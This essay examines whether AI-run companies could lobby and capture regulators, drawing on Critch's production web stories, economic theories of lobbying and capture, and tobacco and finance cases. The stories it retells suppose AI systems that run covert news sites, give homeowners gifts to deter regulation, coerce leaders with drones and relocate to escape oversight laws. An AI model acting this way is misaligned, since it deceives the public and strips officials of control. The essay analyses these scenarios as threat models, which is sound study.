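# Lobbying and regulatory capture by companies run by AI

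## What do the production web stories say about governments and regulators?

A production web is a network of automated companies that trade mainly with one another and can keep operating without human input. The name comes from Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), a blog post that tells several short stories in which AI leads to human extinction, though no single person, company or machine causes it. Governments fail in all of the production web stories.

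That failure raises a political question because a company that profits from permissive rules has a reason to seek them. Firms run by people routinely do so through lobbying, the paid or organised effort to influence the decisions of legislators and officials. An AI-run company (one in which AI systems make the business decisions, whoever owns it on paper) might do the same, and might be better at it. Nobody is known to have documented a company without human management lobbying a government, so for now the idea rests on the stories, analogies with older industries, and what human-run firms already do with AI or on its behalf.

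### The story and its moving parts

In Critch's version 1a, software firms sell "management assistants", programs that read a company's accounts, workflows and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies without it fall behind, so nearly every industry adopts it, and the most automated firms trade heavily with each other because they close deals faster. Firms in materials, real estate, construction and utilities, together with robotic factories that can build almost anything, eventually supply everything the others need. Human workers leave with generous retirement packages.

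Each company roughly maximises production in its own sector, but its true objective is encoded in a large network of parameters that nobody can read, left over from the early days of the software boom. People enjoy plentiful cheap goods and only later realise that the companies' objectives conflict with human survival. By then nobody can switch off the facilities, because they are too well defended and people rely on them too much for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen dwindle until people can no longer survive. In Version 1b, companies automate engineers before managers, but the part about governments is the same.

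Critch varies the details to draw attention to what he calls a robust agent-agnostic process, a tendency in a group that survives interference with any one member and doesn't depend on which member does what. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and the people at the front may change several times on the way. In the production web, the process is competitive pressure to produce. Critch argues that it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind the companies, only that they eventually do. If he is right, repairing one agency or closing one company would change little, and the better remedy is to reduce the pressure itself. But Critch assumes in the stories that banks and governments eventually fall behind, and doesn't derive it. In a review under his post, one reader objects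 that he has a large part of the economy always making the most efficient change available, when big firms can stay inefficient for a long time and customers can turn against them.

### How the governments fail

In Critch's version 1a, auditors and courts both struggle to hold the automated companies in check. Banks are too slow for the companies, so they switch to purely digital currencies, and auditors who look for a paper trail in ordinary money find very little. The courts rely on the consumer welfare standard, the approach in US antitrust law under which judges ask whether a company's conduct leaves consumers worse off, chiefly through higher prices or lower output. A company that supplies consumers with plenty of cheap goods is hard to fault under that standard.

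Critch takes this point too far, because the standard comes from antitrust law. A firm that drains an aquifer is also subject to environmental and property law, where low prices are no defence, and he doesn't explain why those laws would fail too.

Regulators are much better equipped in version 1c. Some banks automate and keep pace with the companies, and governments demand regular, detailed reports on what the companies spend, how the spending serves their business objectives and how those objectives will benefit society. But some countries loosen their rules to attract production web companies, and their output and exports boom. Countries with tighter rules either loosen theirs too or become less important. When citizens later appeal to officials to shut the web down, the officials see no way to do it without a civil war, in which their opponents would include the people who depend on the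 companies to survive.

Governments come to the companies in version 1c, so the companies don't have to ask for anything. The companies are more active in a later retelling, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025). There, several governments pass laws that require human oversight of major business decisions. The management AIs calculate that compliance would slow them down, so they announce plans to relocate, or they turn their companies into organisations with no legal home. Other states immediately offer tax incentives, because such companies bring in revenue and need no schools or hospitals. Politicians in the strict countries are blamed for unemployment and lost taxes. Treaties to limit automation collapse because any country that cheats gains a decisive advantage. Unlike Critch, Grey and Segerie add that by this stage most legal and political systems can't run without automated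 systems either, because those systems gather and present the information that officials use. Governments would then be regulating the companies with facts that automated systems had selected.

Version 1d, the fast one, comes closest to an influence campaign. Its companies are decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which here means software agents that find business partners, bargain by email and collect their share of the profits in a digital currency. Within about 90 days, one of them sets up anonymous news sites and hides that a DAO runs them. The sites first leak true information about existing companies in ways that push those companies towards deals with DAOs. Later, almost everyone in the world is reading articles that DAOs have picked to make the new economy look good.

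Meanwhile, a DAO that has grown rich on the stock market buys control of major real estate companies and builds free solar-powered homes, 10,000 a day at first and 100,000 a day by the end of the first year. House prices fall, which would normally anger homeowners, but many of them receive free cars, yachts and sometimes new houses. Critch writes that this is "to deter them from regulatory opposition". Other DAOs subsidise the building because it improves the public's view of DAOs. Some officials worry, but the DAOs look like a blessing and don't alarm everybody as a pandemic would, so governments respond slowly and without coordination.

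Even here, no DAO meets a legislator to discuss a bill, pays for an election campaign or files an objection to a proposed rule. The only direct dealings with heads of state concern an agreement to abolish nuclear weapons, and armed drones visit some of the leaders to secure their consent, which is coercion rather than lobbying. The companies in version 1d influence public opinion and property owners, and this leads to official inaction.

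Paul Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), a companion piece that Critch's post prompted him to publish, does mention lobbyists, in a single sentence. In some fields the rules don't change and people work around them, in others corruption is endemic, and in others regulators adopt policies "pushed by ML-enhanced lobbyists" (ML is machine learning). Christiano disputes Critch's explanation of why the companies drift away from their owners' interests. Regulation in his story also has some success for a while. When criminals start using drones to steal and kidnap, governments build a system for tracing each attack to someone who has to pay for it, and the attacks stop. The governments reject only the proposals that would make them less competitive, and they can no longer tell what the accepted ones do.

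### The comparison with oil and tobacco

Two years later, *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) connects the production web to real lobbying. It sorts the ways AI could harm a whole society according to who is accountable, and places a new version of the production web under "diffusion of responsibility", the category for harms that nobody in particular caused. Before the story, it addresses the doubt that something as diffuse as an industry could threaten the world. People built the fossil fuel industry, it argues, yet that industry is now very difficult to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies in many jurisdictions have interfered with regulation. It says the same of tobacco "for many years". It adds that an unchecked AI industry could behave similarly, and much faster where AI thinks and acts faster than people do.

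The paper's argument about capture is limited to this comparison, which takes up one short paragraph. Critch and Russell support it by citing an edited book on regulatory capture, a 2006 review of the subject by the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, and a 2019 work on tobacco. Their retold story then returns to the older pattern, in which auditors can't follow the companies' records and people can't agree on when or how to stop the companies. Their analysis refers to "shortfalls in regulatory efforts", a phrase that covers both regulators who can't keep up and regulators the companies have captured.

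A regulator who has fallen behind needs different remedies from one who has come to serve the industry. More staff and better records help the first much more than the second.

The cited book, *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014), accepts that capture is real and dangerous but argues that observers very often see it where nobody has shown it. Its best example is an 1892 letter from Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon afterwards became US attorney general. He advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the new Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission could be made useful to the railroads and would grow friendlier over time. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads captured their regulator, but the book points out that it proves only what one observer with a stake in the outcome predicted. The production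 web stories are also predictions, and they are offered as illustrations.

### What counts as capture, and how firms reach officials

New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* quotes the book's definition of capture as regulation that is "consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest" and towards the regulated industry's interest by the intent and action of the industry itself. By this definition, a single favour is not capture, and neither is a bad rule that the industry did nothing to obtain. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, concedes that "public interest" is hard to define and suggests, as one yardstick, the purposes that Congress has written into statutes and the courts have upheld.

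Much of what happens in Critch's stories falls outside this definition. The baffled auditors in version 1a are not captured, and neither are the countries in 1c that voluntarily loosen their rules to attract business. The relocation threats in Grey and Segerie's retelling and the gifts to homeowners in 1d fit better. Dal Bó's definition, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes, is far wider and includes any process through which special interests affect state intervention. It would cover more of the stories, but also a good deal of ordinary politics. The narrower definition requires evidence of intent, which may be harder to find when a company is run by AI. Investigators usually establish intent from memos, letters and testimony, and a company whose aims are stored in unreadable parameters may have none of these.

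Four further terms describe the routes by which a company, whoever or whatever runs it, can try to steer American rules:

- Notice and comment is the procedure in which a US agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments from anyone who cares to send them, and must answer the significant ones.
- A mass comment campaign is an organised effort to send an agency many similar comments, whether or not the senders are real people.
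- Astroturfing means making a paid campaign look like spontaneous support from ordinary citizens. The anonymous news sites in version 1d are a close relative, since they hide who is speaking.
- A super PAC is a political committee that may take unlimited contributions from individuals, corporations, unions and other committees to pay for independent election spending, as the FEC's *Political Action Committees (PACs)* explains (the FEC is the US election regulator). An older FEC page, *Super PACs and Other Independent Expenditure Filers*, gives the main restriction: a candidate or party may not request the spending or cooperate in it.

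### Three claims inside one worry

The fear that AI-run companies would out-lobby people contains three separate claims, and any of them could fail while the others hold.

The production web stories assume that companies run by AI would try to influence the rules. In Critch and Russell's version, the companies learn their aims by imitating human business leaders, and end up pursuing a mixture of profitability, size, market share and social status. Human leaders with those aims lobby, so software that copies their decisions probably would too. That inference is not in the paper, but it needs no unusual assumptions. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, predicts that human-run AI companies will lobby against restraint, as they already do against attempts at regulation, and may use their own systems to sway the public. It also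 mentions one case of an AI company apparently funding an AI-generated news site to discredit critics. This resembles the anonymous sites in Critch's story, except that people were in charge.

A much stronger claim is that AI-run companies would lobby better than the human interests on the other side. The only advantage Critch and Russell cite is speed. Speed helps with reading bills and drafting letters, but it is less obviously useful in a half-hour meeting with a legislator who wants to know how constituents will react to a vote. John Nay gives a more specific reason for concern in *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (2023). He argues that firms have an incentive to steadily reduce human oversight when software assesses policy ideas and writes to agencies and congressional staff. He suggests that lobbying "may be the first crack in AI influence on public policy". If so, machine-run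 lobbying is likely to arrive early, inside companies that people still manage. It would not necessarily win, because the other side can buy the same software.

The remaining claim, which the stories emphasize most, is that the result would be hard to undo. In the stories, the permanence comes from dependence and from well-defended factories, and hardly at all from law. A legislature can repeal a rule that an industry wrote for itself more easily than it can replace the companies that supply food and power. In the best ending that Critch and Russell allow, a shutdown brings decades of economic dislocation and possibly famine. Their tobacco example suggests that an industry's influence can be reversed, since "for many years" implies that the industry's hold eventually weakened and that the public had those years in which to loosen it.

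## How do companies turn money and expertise into favourable rules, and which steps could AI take over?

Critch and the writers who retold his story say very little about how a company gets a rule it wants. Economists and political scientists have studied this since the 1960s and describe several different routes. A company can give money to politicians, do research and drafting for legislators who already agree with it, send an agency more material than its staff can review, or offer officials a job. Tai (2019) lists the usual ways to reach a US agency. The formal ones include advisory committees, written comments on proposed rules and testimony at hearings, and the informal ones include personal meetings and social gatherings.

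Each route to favourable rules uses something scarce, such as money, analysis, trust or an official's time. AI makes some of these much easier to obtain and hardly affects others.

### Why a small group with a large stake tends to win

Suppose a rule would earn one company $100 million and cost ten million people $20 each. The public would lose $200 million, twice what the company gains, and would presumably reject the rule in a vote. But a person who stands to lose $20 has little reason to spend an afternoon reading about it. Even someone who does read about it would do better to let others pay for a campaign against it, because people who contribute nothing also keep their $20 if the campaign succeeds. The company doesn't have this collective action problem, because it makes a single decision and keeps the whole gain.

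The economist Mancur Olson worked out this reasoning in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Gregory Dickinson's *Law Proofing the Future* cites Olson and applies his argument to AI. Dickinson expects the largest technology firms to shape the rules meant to regulate them, which he gives as one reason to write fewer new laws about technology. Olson's argument doesn't settle whether there should be fewer, since a small group with a large stake can also organise to block a law that would protect everybody else.

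The economist George Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), treated regulation as something an industry buys from a political party. According to ProMarket (2021), he took from Olson the conclusion that compact groups of producers organise better than consumers. In his most famous sentence, Stigler claims that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation and that it works mainly for the industry's benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that people now closely associate the article with regulatory capture, although Stigler never used that phrase in it.

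Stigler lists four things an industry may want from the state: direct subsidies, limits on new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products or promote complementary ones, and official price-fixing. Industries often prefer limiting new competitors to receiving subsidies, because a subsidy would attract new firms that take a share of it. He notes that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then regulated US airlines, hadn't allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938.

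Stigler's clearest example of an industry using rules against a rival comes from the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the railways. Stigler then compared weight limits across 48 states and found that states allowed heavier four-wheel trucks where farmers owned more of them, where the average rail journey was longer (so trucks threatened the railways less), and where the roads were better.

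This pattern fits his theory, but it doesn't show how anybody obtained the rules. His other test, on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and dentists, gave weaker evidence. More than half of his estimates were not statistically significant, and he admitted that the results were not robust. A later essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses, which seems fair.

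Stigler argues that a party needs votes and resources, so an industry that wants favourable rules must be ready to supply both. The resources can be campaign contributions, help with fund-raising or jobs for party workers. AI doesn't directly make these cheaper, since a $5,000 donation still costs $5,000, but a very profitable AI-run company would have more to give.

A company without employees would find it harder to supply votes than a car factory, which brings its workers and their families. The company would have to find voters among its owners, its customers and the towns that depend on it, or spend money to persuade strangers. AI may well make that persuasion cheaper, but an industry with a large workforce already has a block of voters.

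Stigler also gives a reason to think AI could help the public. Voters ignore small losses because learning about them takes more effort than the losses are worth. He expected the problem to shrink with "any reduction in the cost to the citizen of acquiring information" and expressing a preference. A chatbot that explains in a minute how a proposed rule would affect a household makes that information much easier to get, though people would still be tempted to leave the complaining to others.

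An industry with many firms has a milder form of the same problem, because each firm would like the others to pay the lobbyists. Stigler mentions a proposed solution, elaborated by Olson, in which a trade association sells its members useful services and uses the income to lobby. He adds that nobody had tested it. Automated companies that strike deals with each other quickly might share the cost of a campaign more easily. They would still disagree about what to ask for, as railways and truckers did.

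### Why the winner doesn't get everything

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, turned Stigler's argument into a mathematical model, partly because he was dissatisfied with some of its conclusions. In his model, an official chooses a group to benefit and wants the largest possible majority, *M*:

*M* = *n* · *f* − (*N* − *n*) · *h*

There are *N* voters, of whom *n* belong to the favoured group. The probability that a member of the group supports the official is *f*, and the probability that anyone else opposes the official is *h* (both are net figures, which allow for some people voting the other way). Support depends on how much each member gains after costs, *g*:

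*g* = (*T* − *K* − *C*(*n*)) / *n*

*T* is the total amount the official transfers to the group from everyone else, *K* is what the group spends to reduce opposition, and *C*(*n*) is the cost of organising *n* people. Opposition rises with the rate at which the official taxes the losers, and falls as the group spends more per loser to win them over. The "tax" can be a higher price or any other loss that the rule imposes.

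The official increases the transfer until the support gained from the last dollar equals the opposition it provokes. Since a higher tax always creates more opposition, even an industry that wins outright gets a smaller transfer than it would from somebody who worked only for its benefit. Peltzman also shows that an official can gain by treating the losers differently. Some consumers may get a subsidised price and join the winning side, while some producers lose out. The gifts to homeowners in Critch's version 1d work in a similar way, except that no official arranges them.

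AI could reduce *C*(*n*), which would leave the group with more to keep. If it made persuasion cheaper, each dollar of *K* would buy more of it, and the official could then probably grant a larger favour. If it made voters better informed, they would react more strongly to a given loss, which would reduce the favour. So AI might change the size of the favours industries win, even where the same industries keep winning.

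Large firms can also gain from rules that do some good, including rules they never asked for. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two of Peltzman's later examples. Small innovators struggle more than established companies with the cost of proving to the US Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying drove many smaller banks out of business.

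### Helping legislators who already agree

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) collects evidence that lobbyists do not usually pay legislators for votes. One study it cites estimated that US farm groups won votes by raising their contributions by only $180 during the debate on the 1985 farm bill, and by $130 in 1990. It would be strange for legislators to sell their votes for so little. Lobbyists also spend most of their time with legislators who already support them, which is a poor way to change minds. And legislators regularly meet research and campaign groups that have no money to give them. Serlin and You (2026), writing about trade policy, agree that the evidence on how lobbying works fits badly with the idea that it is an exchange of favours.

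Hall and Deardorff explain these puzzles by treating lobbying as a subsidy. A legislator cares about many issues but has a small staff. To make progress on any one issue, she or her staff have to read reports, draft amendments, write speeches and find out how colleagues will vote. A lobbyist specialises in one issue and does part of this work for free. This help lets the legislator do more about the opinions she already holds, without changing them.

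The effect depends on the kind of help. If the lobbyist supplies the text of a speech that the legislator had already decided to give, the office saves some time and may spend most of it on other issues. Hall and Deardorff think lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, where the recipient has to contribute something too. For example, a lobbyist suggests a good amendment, and the legislator tells an assistant to drop other work and develop it with the lobbyist. The office then does more on the lobbyist's issue and less on others. This explains why lobbyists concentrate on their strongest allies, rarely approach undecided legislators and avoid their opponents, who would use the help against them.

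Language models can produce much of the help that lobbyists give legislators. Hall and Deardorff quote a senator from around 1960 who said that lobbyists could tell him in half an hour what would otherwise take him hours of reading. A company with capable AI could supply briefings, draft amendments and speeches to every friendly office at very little cost. But those offices can use the same software. Briefings are valuable to a legislator because her staff don't have time to write them, so a lobbyist's briefing is worth little if her staff could produce it in ten minutes. AI may therefore make this kind of lobbying more common but less influential.

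The lobbyist's other services are harder to automate. Software can track public statements and predict votes from them, but a private count of who will support a bill depends on people who are willing to talk. Lobbyists also need to be trusted. Hall and Deardorff note that lying can ruin a lobbyist in Congress, and that legislators usually work out what a group wants from its past testimony, reports and public positions. A new AI-run company would have no such record, and in Critch's story nobody can read its objectives. It could hire experienced human lobbyists to get round this, so a rich company may be able to solve the problem mainly by spending money.

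A company run by AI would find it harder to do without allies. Only a legislator can offer an amendment or vote on it, and if Hall and Deardorff are right, free research does little for a company whose aims no legislator shares. A company that wants to drain an aquifer will find few natural supporters unless many people in some district depend on the company. In the production web stories many people do, so the companies' economic importance helps them more than any skill at writing briefings.

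Hall and Miler (2021) argue that lobbyists can use the same method to influence agencies, by subsidising legislators who want to challenge an agency's decisions but have little capacity and weak incentives to do so on their own. A challenge takes effort, so an agency that receives one has reason to fear investigations or sanctions if it doesn't respond. AI could weaken this signal. If a legislator's office can produce a detailed letter of complaint in a few minutes, the agency can no longer infer from the letter that the legislator cares enough to follow it up.

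### Burying an agency in information

A US agency that is writing a rule must by law consider what people send it, whereas a legislator can ignore a long report. *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner, 2010) describes how a well-funded company can exploit this duty without bribing or even persuading anyone.

The company sends letters, technical comments, follow-up memos and petitions throughout the life of a rule, and backs them with a credible threat to sue. The agency's staff can't just set the material aside and rely on their own expertise. As the issues become more numerous and more technical, groups that represent the public run short of money and specialists, and find it harder to explain to their donors why the dispute matters. Some drop out, sometimes halfway through. The agency then has nobody to tell it which of the company's points are weak or irrelevant,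 and almost all the threats to sue come from industry. Staff may even be relieved to let industry write the rule, because that is the quickest way to finish it.

Wagner calls this information capture. It can happen even when officials are determined to resist it, and sometimes when the company isn't trying to manipulate anything. She blames the lack of filters. Appeal courts limit the length of written arguments and the time for oral ones, so lawyers have to choose their best points. People who write to an agency face no such limits, and the work of reading what they send falls on the agency.

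Wagner bases her argument on the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) rules on pollution and toxic substances. These are especially technical, so her argument is weaker for rules simple enough to explain in a newspaper paragraph. Courts can correct one-sided rules, but few such rules reach court. *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, also by Wagner, examined all 90 of the EPA's rules on toxic air emissions and found that courts had reviewed only 8% of them.

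AI probably changes this route more than any other, because it is limited by the supply of technical text and analysis. A company that once paid consultants for a few long reports could produce thousands of pages of detailed, relevant argument for the same money. It wouldn't need a mass comment campaign, because the burden on staff comes from how difficult the material is, not how many people send it.

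AI can also help an agency sort and summarise comments, or help a small environmental group follow a dispute that it previously had to abandon. But somebody still has to check the summaries, because an agency that misses a company's one good argument may lose in court, while the company loses little if its other nine are weak. AI also doesn't give outsiders the facts that a company keeps to itself, such as the real cost of reducing its emissions. Wagner counts secrecy among the obstacles that keep other groups out.

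### Jobs, friendships and a shared outlook

Companies also influence rules through people who move between an industry and the agency that regulates it, a pattern known as the revolving door. E&E News' *Emails reveal industry's revolving door at air office* describes a lobbyist who had opposed tougher air regulations before joining the EPA, where she led work on a policy meant to create permanent barriers to stricter standards. The article reports that top appointees in the agency's air office consistently come from polluting industries or want to join them, and critics say the office's policies reflect this. It is hard to know how much the industry jobs themselves matter, because an administration that wanted weaker rules would choose such people anyway.

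The hope of a future job may affect officials and politicians while they are still in office. Stigler guessed that legislative leaders receive much of their reward outside politics. He thought this might explain why so many politicians are lawyers. Every company needs lawyers, so it can reward a congressman by sending work to his law firm, whereas it would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor.

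Well-paid positions that people want are the scarce input here, and AI doesn't make them any cheaper. A company without human managers would have fewer of them to offer, but it could still pay people, perhaps very well, for legal work, consultancy or a seat on a board.

Officials can also come to favour an industry when nobody has offered them anything. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the classic account of capture, which depends on unequal stakes and the difficulty of organising, with newer theories of "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry convinces its regulators to think as it does. This seems to require familiarity and respect, which people usually build over years of working together. An AI-run company would start with neither. It might not need them if officials come to rely on AI systems to summarise evidence and suggest wording, because officials could then pick up the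 software's assumptions. This is speculative, and would mostly help the firms that supply the software to governments.

### An illustration with numbers

The economist Gordon Tullock introduced a simple model of contests in which each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. It roughly shows what happens when advocacy becomes cheaper for one side or both. The figures here are made up and continue the example of the rule that earns a company $100 million.

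The company has a stake of V₁ and buys x₁ units of advocacy at a cost of c₁ each. The public's organised stake is V₂, and its campaigners buy x₂ units at c₂ each. The company wins with probability p = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂), so it chooses x₁ to make p · V₁ − c₁ · x₁ as large as possible. It keeps buying until one more unit would add no more to its expected winnings than the unit costs:

V₁ · x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁

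The campaigners follow the same reasoning:

V₂ · x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₂

Dividing one equation by the other gives x₁ / x₂ = (V₁/c₁) / (V₂/c₂), and therefore:

p = (V₁/c₁) / (V₁/c₁ + V₂/c₂)

Ten million people lose $20 each, or $200 million in total. Suppose that, because of the collective action problem, they organise as if only 5% of that, or $10 million, were at stake. If both sides start with the same costs, the company wins 100/110 of the time, or 91%.

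| Case | Company's chance of winning | Company spends | Public spends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 91% | $8.3 million | $0.8 million |
| Only the company's costs fall tenfold | 99% | $1.0 million | $0.1 million |
| Both sides' costs fall tenfold | 91% | $8.3 million | $0.8 million |
| The public organises half its stake, at the original costs | 50% | $25 million | $25 million |

When advocacy becomes cheaper for both sides, their chances of winning don't change. Each side spends as much as before and gets ten times as much advocacy, so officials have ten times as much to read. If only the company's advocacy becomes cheaper, its chances improve, but less than one might expect, because it was already winning most of the time. The company also spends much less than before, because its opponents nearly stop lobbying. Low spending on lobbying can therefore be a sign that a company faces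 little resistance, which is close to what Wagner describes when public groups leave a rulemaking.

The public's odds improve most when it organises more of its stake. If it organised $100 million of its $200 million loss, the odds would be even, and the company would have to spend three times as much as it did at the start. A tenfold fall in the public's costs alone would also make the odds even.

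A tenfold fall in cost may be realistic for AI itself. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, estimates that an expensive AI capability becomes about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. But advocacy also takes access, trust and people's time, which don't get cheaper as computing does. If writing and analysis make up half the cost of advocacy, even free AI would only halve the total. If only one company had this advantage, it would win 95% of the time instead of 99%.

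The model leaves out a great deal. It assumes that officials have no views of their own and respond only to the amount of advocacy, whereas in Hall and Deardorff's theory lobbyists need legislators who already agree with them. If each extra unit of advocacy has less effect than the last, the company's advantage shrinks. For example, if influence grows with the square root of the number of units, the company wins 76% of the time at the start. The model also covers only a single contest over a fixed prize. In Peltzman's model, officials can offer the company a smaller favour, and real companies can try again the next year.

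Equal costs leave the odds unchanged if there is no limit to how much officials can read. But an official who receives ten times as much material may stop reading most of it and listen to people she already knows, which would shift the odds towards whoever has access.

The 5% is also an assumption, and cheaper AI might change it by helping people notice their losses and find each other. If they organised 10% of their stake instead, the company's chance would fall from 91% to 83%.

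## What did capture look like in tobacco, finance and fossil fuels?

Theories of lobbying explain how an industry could obtain the rules it wants. It is harder to prove that a particular industry did. Carpenter and Moss set out what a proof would need. Anyone who claims that an industry has captured a regulator should be able to:

- describe the public interest in the matter, clearly enough that somebody else could show the description to be wrong
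- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted
- show that the industry intended the change, and did enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Most accusations of capture fall well short of proving it. Carpenter and Moss compare the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father and son a few days before somebody murders the father. The police would want to talk to the son, but a court couldn't convict him on the quarrel alone. Similarly, an official who takes a job with a company she used to regulate gives people reason to suspect capture, but the job alone doesn't prove it.

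Rules that suit an industry can have innocent explanations. In 1992 the economist W. Kip Viscusi noted that large firms stopped asking for changes to US cotton dust limits once they had paid to comply. He inferred that they liked the rules because the expense kept newcomers out. Carpenter and Moss reply that a rule may also survive because Congress finds it hard to change anything or the public supports it.

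In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the last chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter describe a famous example of supposed capture. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to open more of the radio spectrum, and later writers blamed established broadcasters who wanted to keep rivals off the air. David Moss and Jonathan Decker went back to the historical record and found essentially no evidence for this. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

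Ernesto Dal Bó wrote in his 2006 review that empirical evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "is scarce". Carpenter and Moss quote him and considered this still broadly correct when their book came out. In a footnote noted by New Rambler Review, they admit that probably no case passes their test without controversy. They think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the airline regulator that Stigler also used as an example, comes closest. Because the test is so demanding, it is more useful for finding the weak step in an argument that capture occurred than for deciding whether it did.

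### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss also ask how much damage capture does. Suppose a pollution rule could bring the public $10 billion a year in benefits and costs $4 billion a year to run and obey. If the industry's influence destroys $3 billion of the benefits, the public still comes out $3 billion ahead, and the capture is weak. If it destroys $7 billion, the public loses $1 billion a year and would do better to abolish the rule or replace the agency. That is strong capture, and the condition for it is:

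*B* − *K* − *C* < *η*

*B* stands for the benefits of the regulation, *K* for its costs, *C* for the loss due to capture, and *η* for the smallest net benefit that makes a policy worth having (zero in the example). The labels describe the harm to the public, so an industry could have a lot of control over a rule that is still only weakly captured.

Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, which would make deregulation the wrong response to most captured agencies. They credit existing defences such as judicial review, the press and the duty to take public comments. They call industry pressure for weaker regulation corrosive capture, and think it is now more common than pressure for barriers against competitors.

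The distinction between strong and weak capture is least helpful when corrosive capture succeeds completely. It compares a captured rule with no rule, so it can't measure the harm from a law that an industry prevented. Much of the harm in the production web stories would be of this kind.

### Tobacco: a research body, and a warning on the wrong half of the pack

In January 1954, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, the main US cigarette manufacturers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in several hundred newspapers. It announced that they would jointly fund research into smoking and health through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2006), federal judge Gladys Kessler found that the companies had used the committee and its successor to prolong a false controversy over whether smoking causes disease.

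A body like this only has to make the safety of cigarettes look like an open question, because a legislator who believes that scientists disagree has a respectable reason to wait. By sharing its cost, the companies also avoided a collective action problem.

Most of what the public knows about capture in tobacco came out through leaks and lawsuits. Merrell Williams, a paralegal at a law firm that worked for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, secretly copied thousands of pages of company documents. In 1994 they reached Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. Jeffrey Wigand, the company's former head of research, later spoke out on television. Minnesota sued the industry and forced it to hand over millions of pages, and settlements in 1998 required the companies to make their documents public.

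These documents are strong evidence of intent, but they mainly concern how the companies deceived the public rather than any influence over regulators. A more recent case in Bangladesh shows a much clearer change in policy.

In 2013 Bangladesh amended its tobacco law to require picture warnings on the upper half of every pack. Shahriar, Hasan and colleagues (2023) report in *Tobacco industry interference to undermine the development and implementation of graphic health warnings in Bangladesh* that the warnings were still on the lower half in May 2022. They found that the cigarette manufacturers' association and British American Tobacco Bangladesh had lobbied the government directly, mainly by arguing that tobacco benefits the economy. The makers of bidis, cheap hand-rolled cigarettes, didn't oppose the warnings.

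This case meets the test unusually well. The law itself states the public interest, anyone can see the departure from it by looking at a pack, and the companies openly asked for that departure. The evidence is weakest on causation, because Shahriar and colleagues worked from news reports and documents, which show what companies requested more clearly than why officials agreed. This is also probably weak capture, because smokers still see a warning.

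Officials may have had their own reasons to accommodate tobacco companies. *'A contradiction between our state and the tobacco company'* (Abdullah, Wagner-Rizvi and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews with Bangladeshi officials, campaigners, journalists and researchers, and describes close relationships between the government and tobacco companies. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty obliges governments to protect their health policies from the industry. Bangladesh had drafted a guideline for doing this, but it had stalled.

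When Brazil tried to ban menthol and other flavours, the tobacco industry organised protests through front groups of tobacco farmers, went to court, lobbied, and commissioned studies that questioned the reasons for the ban. *Menthol and flavored tobacco products in LMICs*, which reviews the research on poorer countries, reports that this campaign delayed the ban for many years, although the industry's arguments had little scientific basis. *How do tobacco control policies work in low-income and middle-income countries?* describes companies that discredit science in some countries and wear governments down with long legal battles in others.

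*Association between Tobacco Industry Interference Index (TIII) and MPOWER measures* compared 30 countries and found that those with more industry interference had weaker tobacco controls. More interference also went with more daily smoking, though mainly among men. But we can't tell from this correlation how much the lobbying achieved, because a government that doesn't care much about smoking would probably both welcome tobacco executives and pass few controls.

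Some governments have resisted the industry's influence. *Success Counteracting Tobacco Company Interference in Thailand* presents Thailand as an example for other countries. Zatoński, Bertscher and colleagues (2025) observe in *Unpacking complexities surrounding tobacco control policy formulation and tobacco industry interference* that South Africa passed effective controls in the 1990s, but other countries have since overtaken it. The industry's influence can therefore be reversed, but victories over it can be reversed too. The delay in Bangladesh came well after the US settlements had made the companies' methods public.

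### Finance: lenders that lobbied took more risks

The evidence on finance is far more quantitative. Since 1995, US law has required companies to report what they spend on lobbying and which issues they lobby on. In *A Fistful of Dollars*, International Monetary Fund economists Igan, Mishra and Tressel (2011) matched these reports with a database that covers about 90% of US mortgage lending. They wanted to know whether lenders that lobbied before the 2008 financial crisis behaved differently from those that didn't.

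The researchers read the bills named in the lobbying reports and counted only lobbying related to mortgage lending and securitisation, the practice of selling loans on to investors. The lenders they could match spent roughly half a billion dollars on this lobbying between 1999 and 2006. Citigroup, for example, spent $3 million in the first half of 2002 lobbying on related issues and on a bill against predatory lending, which never became law.

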